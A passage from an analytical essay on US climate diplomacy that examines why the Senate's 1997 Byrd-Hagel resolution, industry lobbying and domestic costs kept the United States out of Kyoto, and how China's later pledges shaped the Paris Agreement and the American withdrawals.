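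The vote could not have shown that, because senators cast it more than four months before the protocol existed. They had agreed on terms for signing a treaty, and some of them still wanted one. Kerry, who had voted yes, protested against the "continued walking-away" in *Kerry Decries Bush Administration Abandonment of Critical Climate Change Treaty* (Office of Senator Kerry, 2001).

In the same letter, Bush dropped a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants. He cited electricity prices, energy shortages in California and the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge", none of which depended on what China did. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Turns His Back on Global Warming Treaty* reported that in June he called the protocol "fatally flawed".

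The treaty could still enter into force if 55 parties ratified it, including Annex I countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, the other Annex I countries could reach 55% only if Russia joined. McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, describe how President Vladimir Putin used this leverage to win almost twice as much credit for Russia's forests. Concessions to several countries in 2001 raised the average limit from 96.6% of 1990 emissions to an effective 101%. Russia ratified in 2004, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005.

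### Why governments made a treaty the Senate would refuse

In Robert Putnam's theory of two-level games, every country can ratify a treaty only if their win-sets, the agreements each could get approved at home, overlap. Suppose treaties differ only in how much they require of developing countries, on an invented scale from 0 to 10. Developing countries would accept anything up to 4, and the Senate anything from 2 upwards, so a deal is possible between 2 and 4. If American negotiators can convince the others that the Senate insists on at least 4, they may get 4. If the others think this is a bluff and refuse to go above 1, the Senate will approve no deal. If the Senate's minimum really is 6, no deal is possible, however skilled the negotiators are.

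Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government concludes an agreement and then cannot get it ratified. Such cases are easy to understand when the legislature's views are uncertain. But the Senate had published its terms before Kyoto, so negotiators who looked ahead should not have agreed to a treaty that didn't meet those terms. Hovi and colleagues set out to explain why negotiators did so anyway.

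Interviewers spoke with nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans in 2007 and 2008. Some had negotiated in Kyoto and others had watched the talks as researchers or campaigners. The interviewers first asked an open question about why the United States had stayed out, then read three explanations aloud and asked for comments. Each explanation drops one assumption of the theory.

| Explanation | Assumption it drops | Support from interviewees |
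|---|---|---|
| Other governments thought the Senate was bluffing, and the White House thought it could fix the terms after signing | Negotiators know what each legislature will approve | Considerable |
| Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it | Negotiators judge a treaty only on its merits | Little |
| The White House had given up on the Senate and wanted to look climate-friendly | Negotiators have no aims of their own | Most, but also the harshest criticism |

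Several Europeans admitted misjudging the Senate. One German said most delegations overestimated the president's power, and another recalled people dismissing the resolution with the remark that "Parliaments pass resolutions all the time". A Norwegian said Europeans suspected the Americans of "hiding behind the Senate". Others found it hard to believe that anyone could have mistaken a unanimous vote for a bluff. An American pointed out that the White House and Congress were on too bad terms to have coordinated a bluff. Misjudgement may explain why Europeans pushed for a tougher target, but it explains less of what the White House did, since its officials had written in September that their proposals would not satisfy the Senate.

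The idea that Europeans were content to go ahead without the United States had some support among the Germans, whose ministers needed a treaty they could defend to voters. Most interviewees rejected it. Europeans had accepted emissions trading, which they disliked, to keep the Americans in. Two interviewees thought people had come up with the idea mainly after 2001, to make the best of Bush's decision.

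Those who thought the White House had given up pointed to Gore's concession on the target and to the lack of any strategy for the Senate. One former State Department official said it was politically useful to Clinton that Congress would take the blame. Wirth later complained, as quoted in American Heritage, that he "could not get a single White House official" to come to his meetings before Kyoto. Critics of this explanation replied that Clinton and Gore cared about the climate, set up a task force to build support and kept looking for a treaty the Senate might accept. Hovi and colleagues also object that if the White House had wanted to blame Republicans, it could have submitted the treaty and made them vote it down.

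The declassified papers support part of this explanation. By September 1997 officials did not expect to get a Kyoto agreement through the Senate on its own, and in February 1998 they were anxious to avoid a debate there. But this does not prove that they only wanted to look good. Officials who sincerely hoped to add developing countries later would have acted much the same way. A former Environmental Protection Agency official told the interviewers that some colleagues believed an existing treaty would eventually make Senate approval easier.

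The interviews have obvious weaknesses as evidence. People were recalling events from a decade earlier, and many had reputations to protect. Hovi and colleagues do not count how many interviewees backed each explanation, so the ranking rests on their judgement. For lack of time and money, they interviewed nobody from a developing country, which is a serious gap because China and India were the countries the Senate wanted to move. The interviews cannot show whether officials in Beijing thought the Senate was bluffing, or whether they would have made an offer if they had believed it. All three explanations also assume that the Senate would have refused. They help explain why governments wrote such a treaty, but they do not show whether senators would have approved it without the resolution.

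### Did the threat of refusal win better terms?

McLean and Stone tested the two-level theory with statistics instead of interviews. If the theory is right, countries where ratification looked difficult should have received more generous limits. They used what was known in 1997 about each country's politics to predict how long ratification would take, then compared this prediction with the gap between the country's Kyoto limit and its projected 2010 emissions. They found no significant relationship. Generous limits did not speed up ratification either. The European Union mattered instead. Its members and applicants ratified faster than other countries, and the applicants accepted tighter limits.

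The American result fits this finding. No government had a more public ratification problem, yet the United States accepted one of the largest cuts. But a pattern across a few dozen countries cannot rule out an effect in one of them. McLean and Stone also measured only the size of the limits, and the United States may have used its leverage to influence the rules. A German interviewee told Hovi and colleagues that American negotiators did use the resolution to press for flexible mechanisms and credit for forests. It is unclear how much this helped, because the administration was already demanding emissions trading before the Senate voted.

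### Could anyone have found 67 votes?

Republicans held 55 Senate seats in 1998, so even if every Democrat had voted for the protocol, it would still have needed 22 Republicans. In their February memo, Clinton's advisers described Chafee as one of their few Republican supporters, but even he agreed with Byrd that the president should not sign right away. They could not count on every Democrat either. Daschle warned that even signing the treaty would divide the party's senators.

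Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, Congress would probably have had to pass new laws to carry it out, which requires a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster. Clinton had tried to raise the price of energy in 1993 with a tax on its heat content, but Congress did not enact it, even though Democrats controlled both chambers.

Bang and colleagues count 11 major environmental agreements that presidents signed between 1989 and 2011 but the United States did not ratify, so Kyoto is not unusual. They attribute the pattern mainly to the difficulty of passing new laws, senators' defence of industries in their states and the credit a president can earn just for signing. Senators can stop a treaty for these reasons without first announcing a reciprocity condition.

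The best argument that the resolution made a difference rests on the size of the vote. Downie found that the White House had told Democrats they could vote yes, to avoid a fight it expected to lose. Several officials later called this a big mistake, because the 95–0 result took on an "iconic status" that a sense-of-the-Senate resolution would not normally have. Without that advice, the vote would probably have been closer, and some senators could have defended the treaty without appearing to change their minds. But even if 40 senators had voted no and all of them had later supported the protocol, the president would still have needed 27 of the other 60 for a two-thirds majority.

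Kyoto as written would therefore almost certainly have failed in the Senate even without the resolution. A treaty in which China and India accepted limits on Byrd's terms might have done better, but governments never produced one, so we don't know how many senators would have voted for it.

### Cause, signal and excuse

The resolution led administration officials to toughen their demands on developing countries and tie ratification to a second round of talks. It was also part of the reason they delayed signing until after Menem's announcement. When the second round came to nothing, they had no treaty they were willing to submit. In this narrower sense, the resolution was one reason the treaty was never submitted, and the Senate's demand blocked it, whatever Byrd had hoped for. But the outcome would probably have been the same without the resolution.

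The White House understood from the resolution that it could not win two-thirds of the Senate. Many Europeans did not understand this, partly because they knew little about the Senate and partly because the administration's conduct suggested otherwise. Gore accepted a tougher emissions target than the delegation had been defending, and Clinton signed the protocol. A foreign government could reasonably have concluded that the Americans did not mean what they said about developing countries. Even a government that believed them could not tell what would satisfy the Senate, because senators read the resolution so differently.

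The resolution was also useful to people who had other reasons for staying out. Clinton could blame Congress for keeping the US out of a treaty that his own economic advisers disliked, though there is little evidence that he planned this. The evidence is clearer for Bush. In a letter, he cited the vote as a verdict on a treaty that senators had not seen when they voted. The same letter also rejected a domestic limit that no foreign country could have affected. If China had accepted a binding target by 2001, Bush would have lost his first objection to Kyoto but could still have relied on his second.

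## Was fear of other countries' inaction the real motive?

Many American opponents of Kyoto, including George W. Bush, complained that the treaty was pointless without the large developing countries and that it would cost too much at home. The complaint about developing countries had a sound basis in 1997. But some of the people who pressed it hardest also fought emissions limits that had nothing to do with China.

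### The case that the worry was sincere

The most alarming evidence of leakage came from a draft report for the administration's own Energy Department. According to the Congressional Record, Hagel read out its conclusions on six industries: petroleum refining, chemicals, paper, iron and steel, aluminium and cement. The draft concluded that limits on these industries would harm them and hardly reduce emissions. The limits would mainly move output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement, which amounts to leakage of nearly 100%.

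All six use a lot of energy, and most sell products that are easy to ship, so leakage should be worse there than in most of the economy. A power station in Ohio, by contrast, can't lose its customers to one in China. Hagel used the finding against the treaty as a whole. Byrd was more careful, mentioning preliminary work by Argonne, one of the department's laboratories, and saying the very bad result was its worst case.

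Senators were right to expect rapid growth in Chinese emissions. Byrd told them that China's coal consumption would rise by 111% between 1995 and 2015, against 22% for the United States, and Hagel expected China to be the largest emitter by 2015. China had already passed the United States when Ben Lieberman (2009) wrote *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation that noted the change. Developing countries as a group had overtaken the rich ones in 2005, a decade before the date given in the resolution.

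Senators often treated growth and leakage as one problem, though they are different. Suppose rich countries cut 100 million tonnes while China's emissions grow by 300 million. If China's emissions would have grown that much anyway, the world emits 200 million tonnes more instead of 300 million more, and the cut has had its full effect. If the treaty drives factories to China and raises the growth to 340 million, leakage cancels 40 million tonnes of the cut. Chinese growth was a very good reason to want China in a treaty, since rich countries could not stabilise the climate by themselves, but it did not make American cuts useless.

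The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, took its position before the Senate did. The labour historian Jeremy Brecher quotes its Executive Council as saying that governments had made "a fundamental error" by negotiating binding limits for rich countries while exempting China, Mexico, Brazil and Korea. NCPA, a free-market think tank, dates the statement to 20 February 1997, five months before the vote. Union members had more reason than most to fear relocation, because a company can open a plant in Mexico and keep its profits, but its American workers can't follow it there.

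Even the unions, however, also complained that energy taxes would fall hardest on poor workers and people with fixed incomes, who would have had to pay those taxes whatever China did.

### The Global Climate Coalition

The most prominent industry group against the treaty was the Global Climate Coalition (GCC), which the National Association of Manufacturers set up in June 1989. In *Advocating inaction*, Brulle (2022) reconstructs its history from tax filings, testimony to Congress, press reports, archives and a few interviews. The coalition grew from 16 member organisations to a peak of 79 in 1991. On average, utilities made up about 22% of the membership and coal, steel and rail another 22%. Oil and gas organisations made up 15%, but one of them, the American Petroleum Institute, represented all the major oil companies.

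A steel company could lose orders to a Chinese mill under a treaty that exempted China. A utility that burned coal, or a railway that carried it, had little to fear from Chinese competitors but would lose a lot under any serious limit. Suppose a limit costs a steel company $10 million a year if China stays out and $3 million if China joins, and costs a coal mine $10 million either way. Both companies have a reason to insist publicly that China join. If China agreed, only the steel company would have less reason to oppose the treaty.

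The GCC's behaviour before 1997 suggests that many of its members were in the coal mine's position. By 1990 it was telling Congress that the science was uncertain, that limits would harm the economy and that any agreement had to include developing countries. In Rio in 1992 it called on those countries to cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle believes it designed this demand to rule out any binding limits. That is hard to prove, but the GCC's response to the final convention is consistent with it. The convention gave rich countries greater duties but set no binding emission targets, and the GCC urged the Senate to approve it. The GCC was evidently willing to accept unequal duties as long as the American ones were voluntary.

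The next fight was purely domestic. The convention required the Clinton administration to write a national plan, and through 1993 the GCC lobbied for voluntary measures. The GCC got them and told the manufacturers' association that it had "played a pivotal role".

In July 1995, three months after governments exempted developing countries in Berlin, the GCC's public relations firm drew up a strategy to influence Congress. Its three messages were uncertain science, economic cost and loss of American sovereignty. The exemption was not among them, although the firm listed "diminished competitiveness" as one of the costs.

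The message about science soon became harder to defend. In December 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reported a discernible human influence on the climate. The same month, the GCC's own scientists told it in an internal memo that virtually all the contrarians' arguments were false. The GCC kept using those arguments and joined a public attack on Ben Santer, lead author of the IPCC's key chapter. Governments endorsed the IPCC's report anyway in July 1996, and BP left the coalition that October.

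The GCC had used the argument about developing countries since 1990, so the collapse of its scientific case does not explain why it first took up the argument. The argument did become more prominent later.

In 1997 the Global Climate Coalition worked with Byrd and Hagel to gather support for their resolution. Its chief executive, William O'Keefe, said it met weekly with members of Congress. Brulle thinks the lobbying contributed to the 95–0 vote. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how many senators it persuaded, and lobbyists have an interest in claiming success.

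That September the GCC and several trade associations launched a $13 million campaign called the Global Climate Information Project, about six times what the GCC spent in 1997. American Heritage's *What Happened to the Kyoto Protocol?* (2007) describes coal, car and utility companies advertising against limits in the same period. The project's main slogan was "It's not global and it won't work", but its advertisements also warned that the treaty would raise petrol prices. If China had joined, that could have answered the complaint that the treaty was not global, but the warning about petrol prices would have applied just as well.

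On 13 October, a month after the campaign began, Exxon's chief executive spoke to the World Petroleum Congress in Beijing. In the speech, *Energy*, Lee Raymond (1997) presented energy as the key to growth and a better environment in Asia. Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter* (1997) quotes him as saying that developing countries' most pressing environmental problems were "related to poverty, not global climate change". He also questioned whether the Earth was warming and whether fossil fuels were the cause, according to Climate Files' *1997 Exxon’s Lee Raymond Speech at World Petroleum Congress*.

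Developing countries were defending their exemption with much the same argument about poverty. Meanwhile, a coalition that included Exxon's trade association was paying to tell Americans that the exemption made the treaty worthless. Raymond could consistently hold both views if he wanted no limits anywhere. Someone who wanted China to accept limits would be unlikely to make the poverty argument to an audience in Beijing.

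After the Kyoto conference the organisers tried to raise money for another campaign, but one GCC official said "the appetite just wasn't there for it". Most member companies thought the resolution and the Republican majority in the Senate were enough to stop the treaty. They valued the resolution's condition as a barrier to ratification. If they had seen it as an opening offer in negotiations with China, they would have had to worry that China might accept.

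### What the treaty was supposed to cost

The GCC had been paying for economic studies since July 1989, when it published one predicting that a 20% cut in carbon emissions by 2000 would raise power costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. In June 1998 it circulated another, by the forecasting firm WEFA, that estimated the direct cost of Kyoto at $2,700 for a family of four. That August, a trade newspaper cited a GCC-sponsored study when it reported economic losses of up to $120 billion, compared with White House estimates of $7–12 billion.

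Brulle reports that Paul Bernstein, one of the main economists behind the GCC's studies, later acknowledged that they had deliberately not examined the full cost of failing to act. A study that leaves out that cost can correctly estimate the cost of an emissions limit and still be a poor guide to whether the limit is worth having.

But government analysts also expected Kyoto to be expensive. In October 1998 the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency, projected that compliance would cost between $100 billion and $397 billion a year, a range Lieberman cites in the Heritage paper. The top of that range is more than three times the GCC's $120 billion. Estimates varied so much partly because economists had to guess how the United States would comply. A model that lets companies buy cheap allowances abroad will give a much lower cost than one that requires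 them to make all the cuts at home.

Politicians then overstated some of the figures. Jack Kemp, the Republican candidate for vice president in 1996, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the consulting firm Charles River Associates expected the administration's plans to reduce gross domestic product by 3.3%. Hagel, citing the same firm, told the Senate that economic growth would fall by 1% a year, rising to 3%. He had probably confused a reduction in the size of the economy with a reduction in its annual growth. An economy that ends up 3% smaller than it would have been has lost roughly one year's growth, whereas one that loses three percentage points of growth every year hardly grows at all.

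Something similar may have happened with jobs. Consad Research Corporation predicted about 600,000 job losses by 2000, according to NCPA, while Wendell Ford put the losses at 600,000 a year.

Politicians quoted these totals without separating the cost of losing business to China from the cost of using less coal and oil at home. The response to the 1993 energy tax better shows how Congress felt about the domestic cost. The tax involved no treaty and no exemption for China, yet it met fierce resistance, including from leading Democrats such as David Boren of Oklahoma, an oil state. A senator who cared only about leakage might also have opposed the tax, because it could drive production abroad, but could have asked for a matching charge on imports instead of no tax.

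### Free-riding or a fight at home?

Political scientists have a broader version of this dispute. For a long time, most of them explained weak climate policy by free-riding. Every country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes its own, so each is tempted to leave the work to the rest. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that the main obstacle is instead conflict within each country between those who would lose from climate policy, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain.

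They reasoned that if free-riding were the main problem, governments would respond to one another's policies in kind and would do little without a treaty to restrain free-riders. They reviewed the climate policies that governments had adopted and found support for neither prediction.

Kyoto's history can support either answer. After the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, Australia also refused to ratify it until 2007. If all countries had insisted on strict reciprocity, the rest would have refused too, but most other rich countries ratified the treaty and brought it into force. However, they had first loosened its limits, so it required much less of them.

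Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that standard models of free-riding make neither of the predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger tested. If they are right, we can't tell from the absence of reciprocity whether free-riding is the problem.

In a simple model, ten identical countries each decide how much to cut emissions. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country. A country that cuts *e* units pays *e*²/2, so cutting slightly more costs *e* per unit. A country that considers only itself cuts until this cost reaches 1, at *e* = 1. The other countries' cuts don't affect its choice, because they don't change the cost or benefit of its own next unit. If the countries counted the benefit to all ten, each would cut until *e* = 10.

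The countries in this model act without a treaty and ignore one another. They still do only a tenth of what would be best for them together, entirely because of free-riding.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied to Kennard and Schnakenberg in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* and, as the title shows, held their position. Kennard and Schnakenberg's model shows that a lack of reciprocity cannot rule out free-riding, but it is not evidence that free-riding is what holds governments back. From outside, a country that does little because others would get most of the benefit looks just like one that does little because its coal industry is powerful.

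The political scientist Justin Melnick finds that countries' climate efforts tend to rise with the efforts of others, which complicates both accounts. The textbook model predicts no such response, so the temptation to free-ride may not fully explain how countries respond to one another.

The model is also awkward for the Senate's position, because in it even a country that cares only about its own interests makes some cuts when all the others refuse. Leakage would reduce how much it should cut, perhaps by a great deal, and a country that gained little from a stable climate might cut almost nothing. But to conclude that the United States should make no unconditional cuts because China wouldn't act, a senator also had to believe that the cuts would cost more than they were worth to Americans, or that leakage would cancel almost all of their benefit.

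### Whether voters wanted others to act too

Most Americans say their support for climate action does not depend on what other countries do, which suggests that the fear of acting alone did not come from the public. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, collected surveys from 26 countries. In a 2009 survey for the German Marshall Fund, 76% of 888 Americans said the United States should do as much as it could even if others did less, and 24% said it should do only as much as other countries did. The average across the United States and 12 European countries was 79% to 21%.

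Another series of nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013 used wording much closer to the Senate's. Among people who gave an opinion, on average:

| What the United States should do | Share |
|---|---|
| Reduce emissions regardless of other countries | 80% |
| Reduce them only if other industrialized countries do | 4% |
| Reduce them only if industrialized and developing countries do | 9% |
| Not reduce them | 7% |

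A position that all 95 senators present had voted for in 1997 had the support of about one person in eleven.

Tingley and Tomz then ran their own study with 708 American adults recruited online. They asked what the United States should do about fossil fuels if most other countries used much more, slightly more, the same amount, slightly less or much less. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 when other countries kept their use the same, and it did not fall when they increased it. It was 64 when other countries made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones.

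On average, Americans therefore became more willing to cut when other countries did, but no less willing when other countries polluted more. When others made small cuts instead of no change, 22% of people wanted the United States to do more and 3% wanted it to do less. When others slightly increased their use, 9% wanted to do more to compensate and 7% wanted to do less, so the two groups roughly offset each other. Over half the sample (55%) gave the same answer in all five cases. Another 23% consistently followed other countries, with a somewhat higher share among Republicans (28%) than among Democrats (21%).

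These results need some caution because the online sample was 53% Democratic and only 25% Republican, although the broad pattern held within each party. Respondents could also say their country should make sacrifices without having to make any themselves. To check whether this mattered, Tingley and Tomz reanalysed an earlier experiment that gave Americans a household cost, drawn at random from $6 to $2,400 a year, for a treaty that either included or exempted developing countries. They found no evidence that a higher cost made people care more about including developing countries, as it should have if their main concern was paying while others did not.

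These surveys also do not cover 1997. O'Keefe considered the "not global" campaign very successful at turning the public against Kyoto, and it may have been for a while. But by November 2002, 82% of people with an opinion wanted the United States to cut emissions whatever other countries did, so the advertisements probably did not convince people for long that the United States should wait for China.

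Conditional offers don't seem to work well on foreign voters either. In three experiments across ten major emitting countries, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) found in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* that only unconditional pledges raised support abroad. Saying "we will if you will" may therefore not lead the Chinese or Indian public to put pressure on their governments.

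Senators do not follow average opinion alone. Voters who mildly favour emissions cuts will rarely choose a senator on that basis, while a mining town or a utility may fight hard against such cuts. The gap between the polls and the Senate is what one would expect if organised domestic groups that stood to lose from cuts had more influence on climate policy than the public's feelings about China.

### Motives in a mixed coalition

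A person can sincerely hold several objections at once, so it helps to ask which would have remained if China and India had accepted binding limits.

| Objection to the treaty | If China and India had accepted binding limits |
|---|---|
| Factories will move to exempt countries | Much weaker |
| Developing countries' emissions will outgrow American cuts | Much weaker |
| Coal miners will lose their jobs | Mostly unchanged |
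| Petrol and electricity will cost more | Mostly unchanged |
| The science is uncertain | Unchanged |
| The treaty threatens American sovereignty | Unchanged |

Byrd accepted the science and wanted to start soon, so a Chinese commitment would have met his main complaint, although he still had West Virginia's miners to consider. It would also have removed the AFL-CIO's best argument, but not its argument about energy taxes. The GCC used all the objections in the table at some point, and most of them did not depend on China.

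Ben Lieberman is a clear later example of someone whom no Chinese commitment could have satisfied. In his Heritage paper, he urged the Obama administration to insist on commitments from developing countries in Copenhagen, while calling global warming "an overstated problem". He also argued that any treaty strict enough to reduce emissions would seriously harm the economy, and so would violate the resolution. On this reading, China could help a treaty meet the Senate's condition on developing countries, but any treaty that worked would still fail the condition on economic harm.

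Bush's officials partly credited domestic industry for his decision to reject Kyoto. Their talking points for a June 2001 meeting with the GCC included the line "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." The officials may have been flattering their visitors, so this is weak evidence of what Bush was thinking, but it fits with a letter in which he also cited electricity prices and gave up a limit on American power plants.

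Domestic cost therefore better explains why the opposition was so determined and well funded. The worry about China was often sincere, and it explains why the opposition was so broad. Without it, the coal companies and the senators who doubted the science would have found it much harder to win over Byrd, Kerry and the unions. Because China never offered to make a commitment, we cannot know how many of the 95 senators would have changed sides if it had.

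## What happened when China and other developing countries made climate pledges

In 1997 the Senate objected to a treaty that imposed no new commitments on developing countries. By the end of 2015 nearly every government, including those of China and India, had agreed in Paris to set its own climate target. If the lack of a commitment from China had been the main obstacle, American opposition should have weakened. Some of it did, but about a year after China's most important pledge, Congress voted against limits on emissions from American power plants, and Donald Trump later withdrew the country from the Paris Agreement twice.

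### A new kind of agreement

The change of approach began under George W. Bush, who had rejected Kyoto in 2001. According to Biniaz (2019), in *The Paris Agreement*, by the end of his second term Bush's officials wanted each country to choose its own actions, none of them legally binding, with China and other large developing countries required to take part.

The Bush administration also invited 15 or 16 major economies, with about 80% of the world's emissions, to separate talks. In an interview for Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (*CleanLaw EP112 Transcript*, 2026), Biniaz recalls that some of these governments liked the idea, but only if the United States also returned to the UN negotiations. The administration met this reciprocity condition but then ran out of time, and Biniaz doubts that it had enough credibility on climate to talk other countries out of the Kyoto model.

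Barack Obama's officials adopted much the same plan in 2009, saying from the start that they would reject binding limits for rich countries unless at least the largest developing emitters accepted them too. Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, argues that Obama was the first president to take the Senate seriously as an obstacle. That is unfair to Clinton's advisers, who worried about the Senate constantly, but Obama was the first to get around it, by seeking an agreement with so few new legal obligations that he could join without a Senate vote.

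As the Copenhagen conference was collapsing in December 2009, Obama negotiated the Copenhagen Accord with Brazil, South Africa, India and China. Each country would list its own target or action, and others could review its progress. Many delegations were furious about the secrecy of the talks and the idea that poor countries now had much the same responsibilities as rich ones. The conference refused to adopt the accord, but governments accepted most of its contents in Cancún a year later. More than 80 countries, including all the major economies, eventually made pledges under the accord.

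China promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of national income by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. Argentine officials had designed the same kind of target a decade earlier. If national income doubles while emissions per unit of income fall by 40–45%, total emissions still rise by 10–20%.

The American pledge depended on Congress. In June 2009 the House had passed a bill to cap national emissions, but the Senate had not, so Biniaz had to help word a pledge based on a law that had not been enacted. The United States offered a cut "in the range of 17%", in line with the legislation it expected. The bill failed in 2010. Although senators could fairly say that China had not made the mandatory commitments they had asked for in 1997, its first pledge still did not lead to American legislation.

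### The 2014 announcement and the Paris Agreement

In Durban in 2011, governments agreed to negotiate a new agreement with legal force by 2015. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement* quotes their decision that it would be "applicable to all parties". In Berlin in 1995, governments had promised developing countries that the next agreement would place no new commitments on them.

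China's position still mattered most. In November 2014 Obama and President Xi Jinping announced their countries' targets together. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising around 2030, or earlier if possible, and about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. By Milkoreit's figures, China produced 25% of the world's emissions in 2015 and the United States 13%. She thinks once the two had declared what they would support, no other kind of agreement was conceivable.

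Obama also had more evidence to support his promises than in 2009. He had stopped waiting for Congress and was using regulations, including stricter fuel-economy standards and proposed limits on coal-fired power stations. Emissions were falling, largely because cheap gas was replacing coal. Milkoreit believes these policies persuaded governments that remembered Kyoto to trust an American pledge again, but she also points out that the next president could reverse most of them.

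| | Kyoto, 1997 | Copenhagen, 2009 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a target or planned action | Annex I only | More than 80 | Nearly all |
| Who chose the target | Negotiators, together | Each country | Each country |
| Legal duty to meet it | Yes | No | No |

The Paris Agreement differs from the Copenhagen Accord mainly in its procedures. It legally requires countries to submit a target, explain it, update it and let others review their progress, but not to reach it. New Zealand proposed this combination. The Americans came up with the self-chosen targets, which the agreement calls nationally determined contributions.

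### How American negotiators used the Senate

The European Union and small island states wanted binding targets. American negotiators answered that a treaty containing them would have to go to the Senate, where it would fail. Lange's *Foreign Relations Law As a Bargaining Tool?* shows how completely other governments came to accept this argument. In June 2015 Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who would preside in Paris, told African delegates that if the deal went to Congress, "they will refuse". The negotiators therefore had to find a formula that avoided Congress. The EU's climate commissioner also said that Europe needed the United States to take part and understood its concerns about Congress.

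On the last day of the conference, a dispute over one word nearly wrecked the agreement. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, while developing countries "should" increase their efforts. John Kerry, now secretary of state, had managed the time for the other side in the 1997 Senate debate. He threatened to withdraw American support unless "shall" became "should" for developed countries too. Delegates from some developing countries thought they had already agreed on "shall" and considered the late demand unfair. According to a spokesperson for one group of developing countries, European officials lobbied the group to accept the change, citing the American problem with Congress. The organisers then declared "shall" a typographical error and corrected it, which avoided reopening the talks.

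The Senate's stubbornness had won American negotiators better terms, as the Schelling conjecture predicts. In 1997 some Europeans had thought the Senate was bluffing, but by 2015 they had seen the United States sign Kyoto and then abandon it.

Lange thinks the constraint was real but also convenient. The legal scholar David Wirth had argued that existing laws, such as the Clean Air Act, might let a president accept binding targets without going back to Congress, and American courts usually stay out of such disputes. The Senate also gave the administration's negotiators a good argument against "shall", which they already disliked because it would have bound rich countries and left developing countries free.

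Senators had demanded that China accept binding commitments, and negotiators used that demand to remove binding targets for everyone. The demand amounted to "no limits for us without limits for you", which two countries can satisfy by both accepting limits or both declining them.

### Did Paris meet the Senate's conditions?

Biniaz argues that the resolution technically does not apply to the Paris Agreement. Senators objected to agreements that would impose binding limits on developed countries alone, and the Paris targets are not legally binding. But she thinks the agreement clearly meets the resolution in spirit. Developed and developing countries are in the same system, which was the point of the first condition. The second condition, about serious harm to the economy, is easier to meet. Each country picks its own target, can change it midway and breaks no law by missing it, so a government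 that found its target too expensive could drop it.

Her technical point is hard to dispute, but her claim about the spirit depends on which senators' intentions one considers. Lieberman and Bingaman had wanted developing countries in the agreement on terms suited to their circumstances, and Paris comes fairly close to that. Byrd, who died in 2010, before the Paris Agreement, had insisted on binding limits and might not have been satisfied with a target that China could miss without penalty.

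Hagel, the resolution's other sponsor and a former defence secretary under Obama, testified beside Kerry to a House committee on 9 April 2019. In his *Opening Statement* (2019), he said he had supported the Paris Agreement "because it met the requirements of the Byrd-Hagel resolution". His reason was that all nations would take "measurable, reportable, and verifiable steps" to cut emissions.

The resolution was worded differently and called for mandatory commitments. Hagel had once told colleagues to go back and read it, but by 2019 he was interpreting it rather loosely.

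Hagel had reasons other than China's pledges to change his mind. He had doubted the science in 1997, but in 2019 he testified that scientists had since reduced the uncertainty and that the United States had to act. He also cited two efforts from before Copenhagen: a climate section he wrote for a 2005 energy law and his 2007 attempt to have the intelligence agencies assess the security risks. He said his priorities had never changed. If so, the evidence on climate change had changed his view of what those priorities required, and he would probably have been more willing to accept a deal in 2015 even if China had offered no more than before.

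Critics of the Paris agreement had a respectable case. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *The Paris agreement got the logic of climate action all wrong* (2017) argued that no standards governed the pledges, so a country could promise a great deal or nothing, change its promise at will and face no consequences for falling short. China's 2014 pledge also allowed its emissions to keep rising for about sixteen years while American emissions fell. Since China emitted almost twice as much as the United States, a 14% rise in its emissions would cancel a 27% American cut.

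That sum leaves out what China would have emitted without the pledge. If its emissions would otherwise have risen by 25%, holding the rise to 14% is a real contribution. If they would have levelled off around 2030 anyway, China gave up very little. We can't tell from the announcement alone which is true.

The complaint about rising emissions also gives the 1997 position less support than it seems to, because the resolution left room for developing countries' emissions to grow. A binding promise to peak in 2030 might well have satisfied the resolution as Byrd read it. The stronger objection is that China's pledge was not legally binding, but neither was the American target. Critics who wanted China bound would have had to accept a binding limit on the United States, and most of them did not want one.

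In the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program interview, Biniaz mentions having written a critique of China's latest target. She defends the Paris Agreement on the grounds that neither China nor the United States would have joined a treaty with binding, negotiated targets. She credits the agreement with lowering the warming forecast from nearly four degrees, although the falling price of solar and wind power must explain part of that.

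### The American withdrawals

On 1 June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He said it "punishes" the country and spoke of "draconian" economic burdens. He also complained that China could keep increasing its emissions for another 13 years. Bush had made the same two objections to Kyoto, as had the Senate before him. The resolution also covered agreements after Kyoto, but Biniaz found that it seemed to play no part when the administration and the Senate evaluated Paris, which she calls curious. Perhaps politicians had forgotten a twenty-year-old statement of opinion. Opponents would also have found it awkward to cite, because they would have had to explain why an agreement that included China failed the test.

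The economic objection to the Paris Agreement was weak, since Trump could have replaced Obama's target with an easier one without anyone's permission. Some of his officials wanted to do that, while others wanted to leave both the agreement and the 1992 convention. They compromised by leaving only the agreement.

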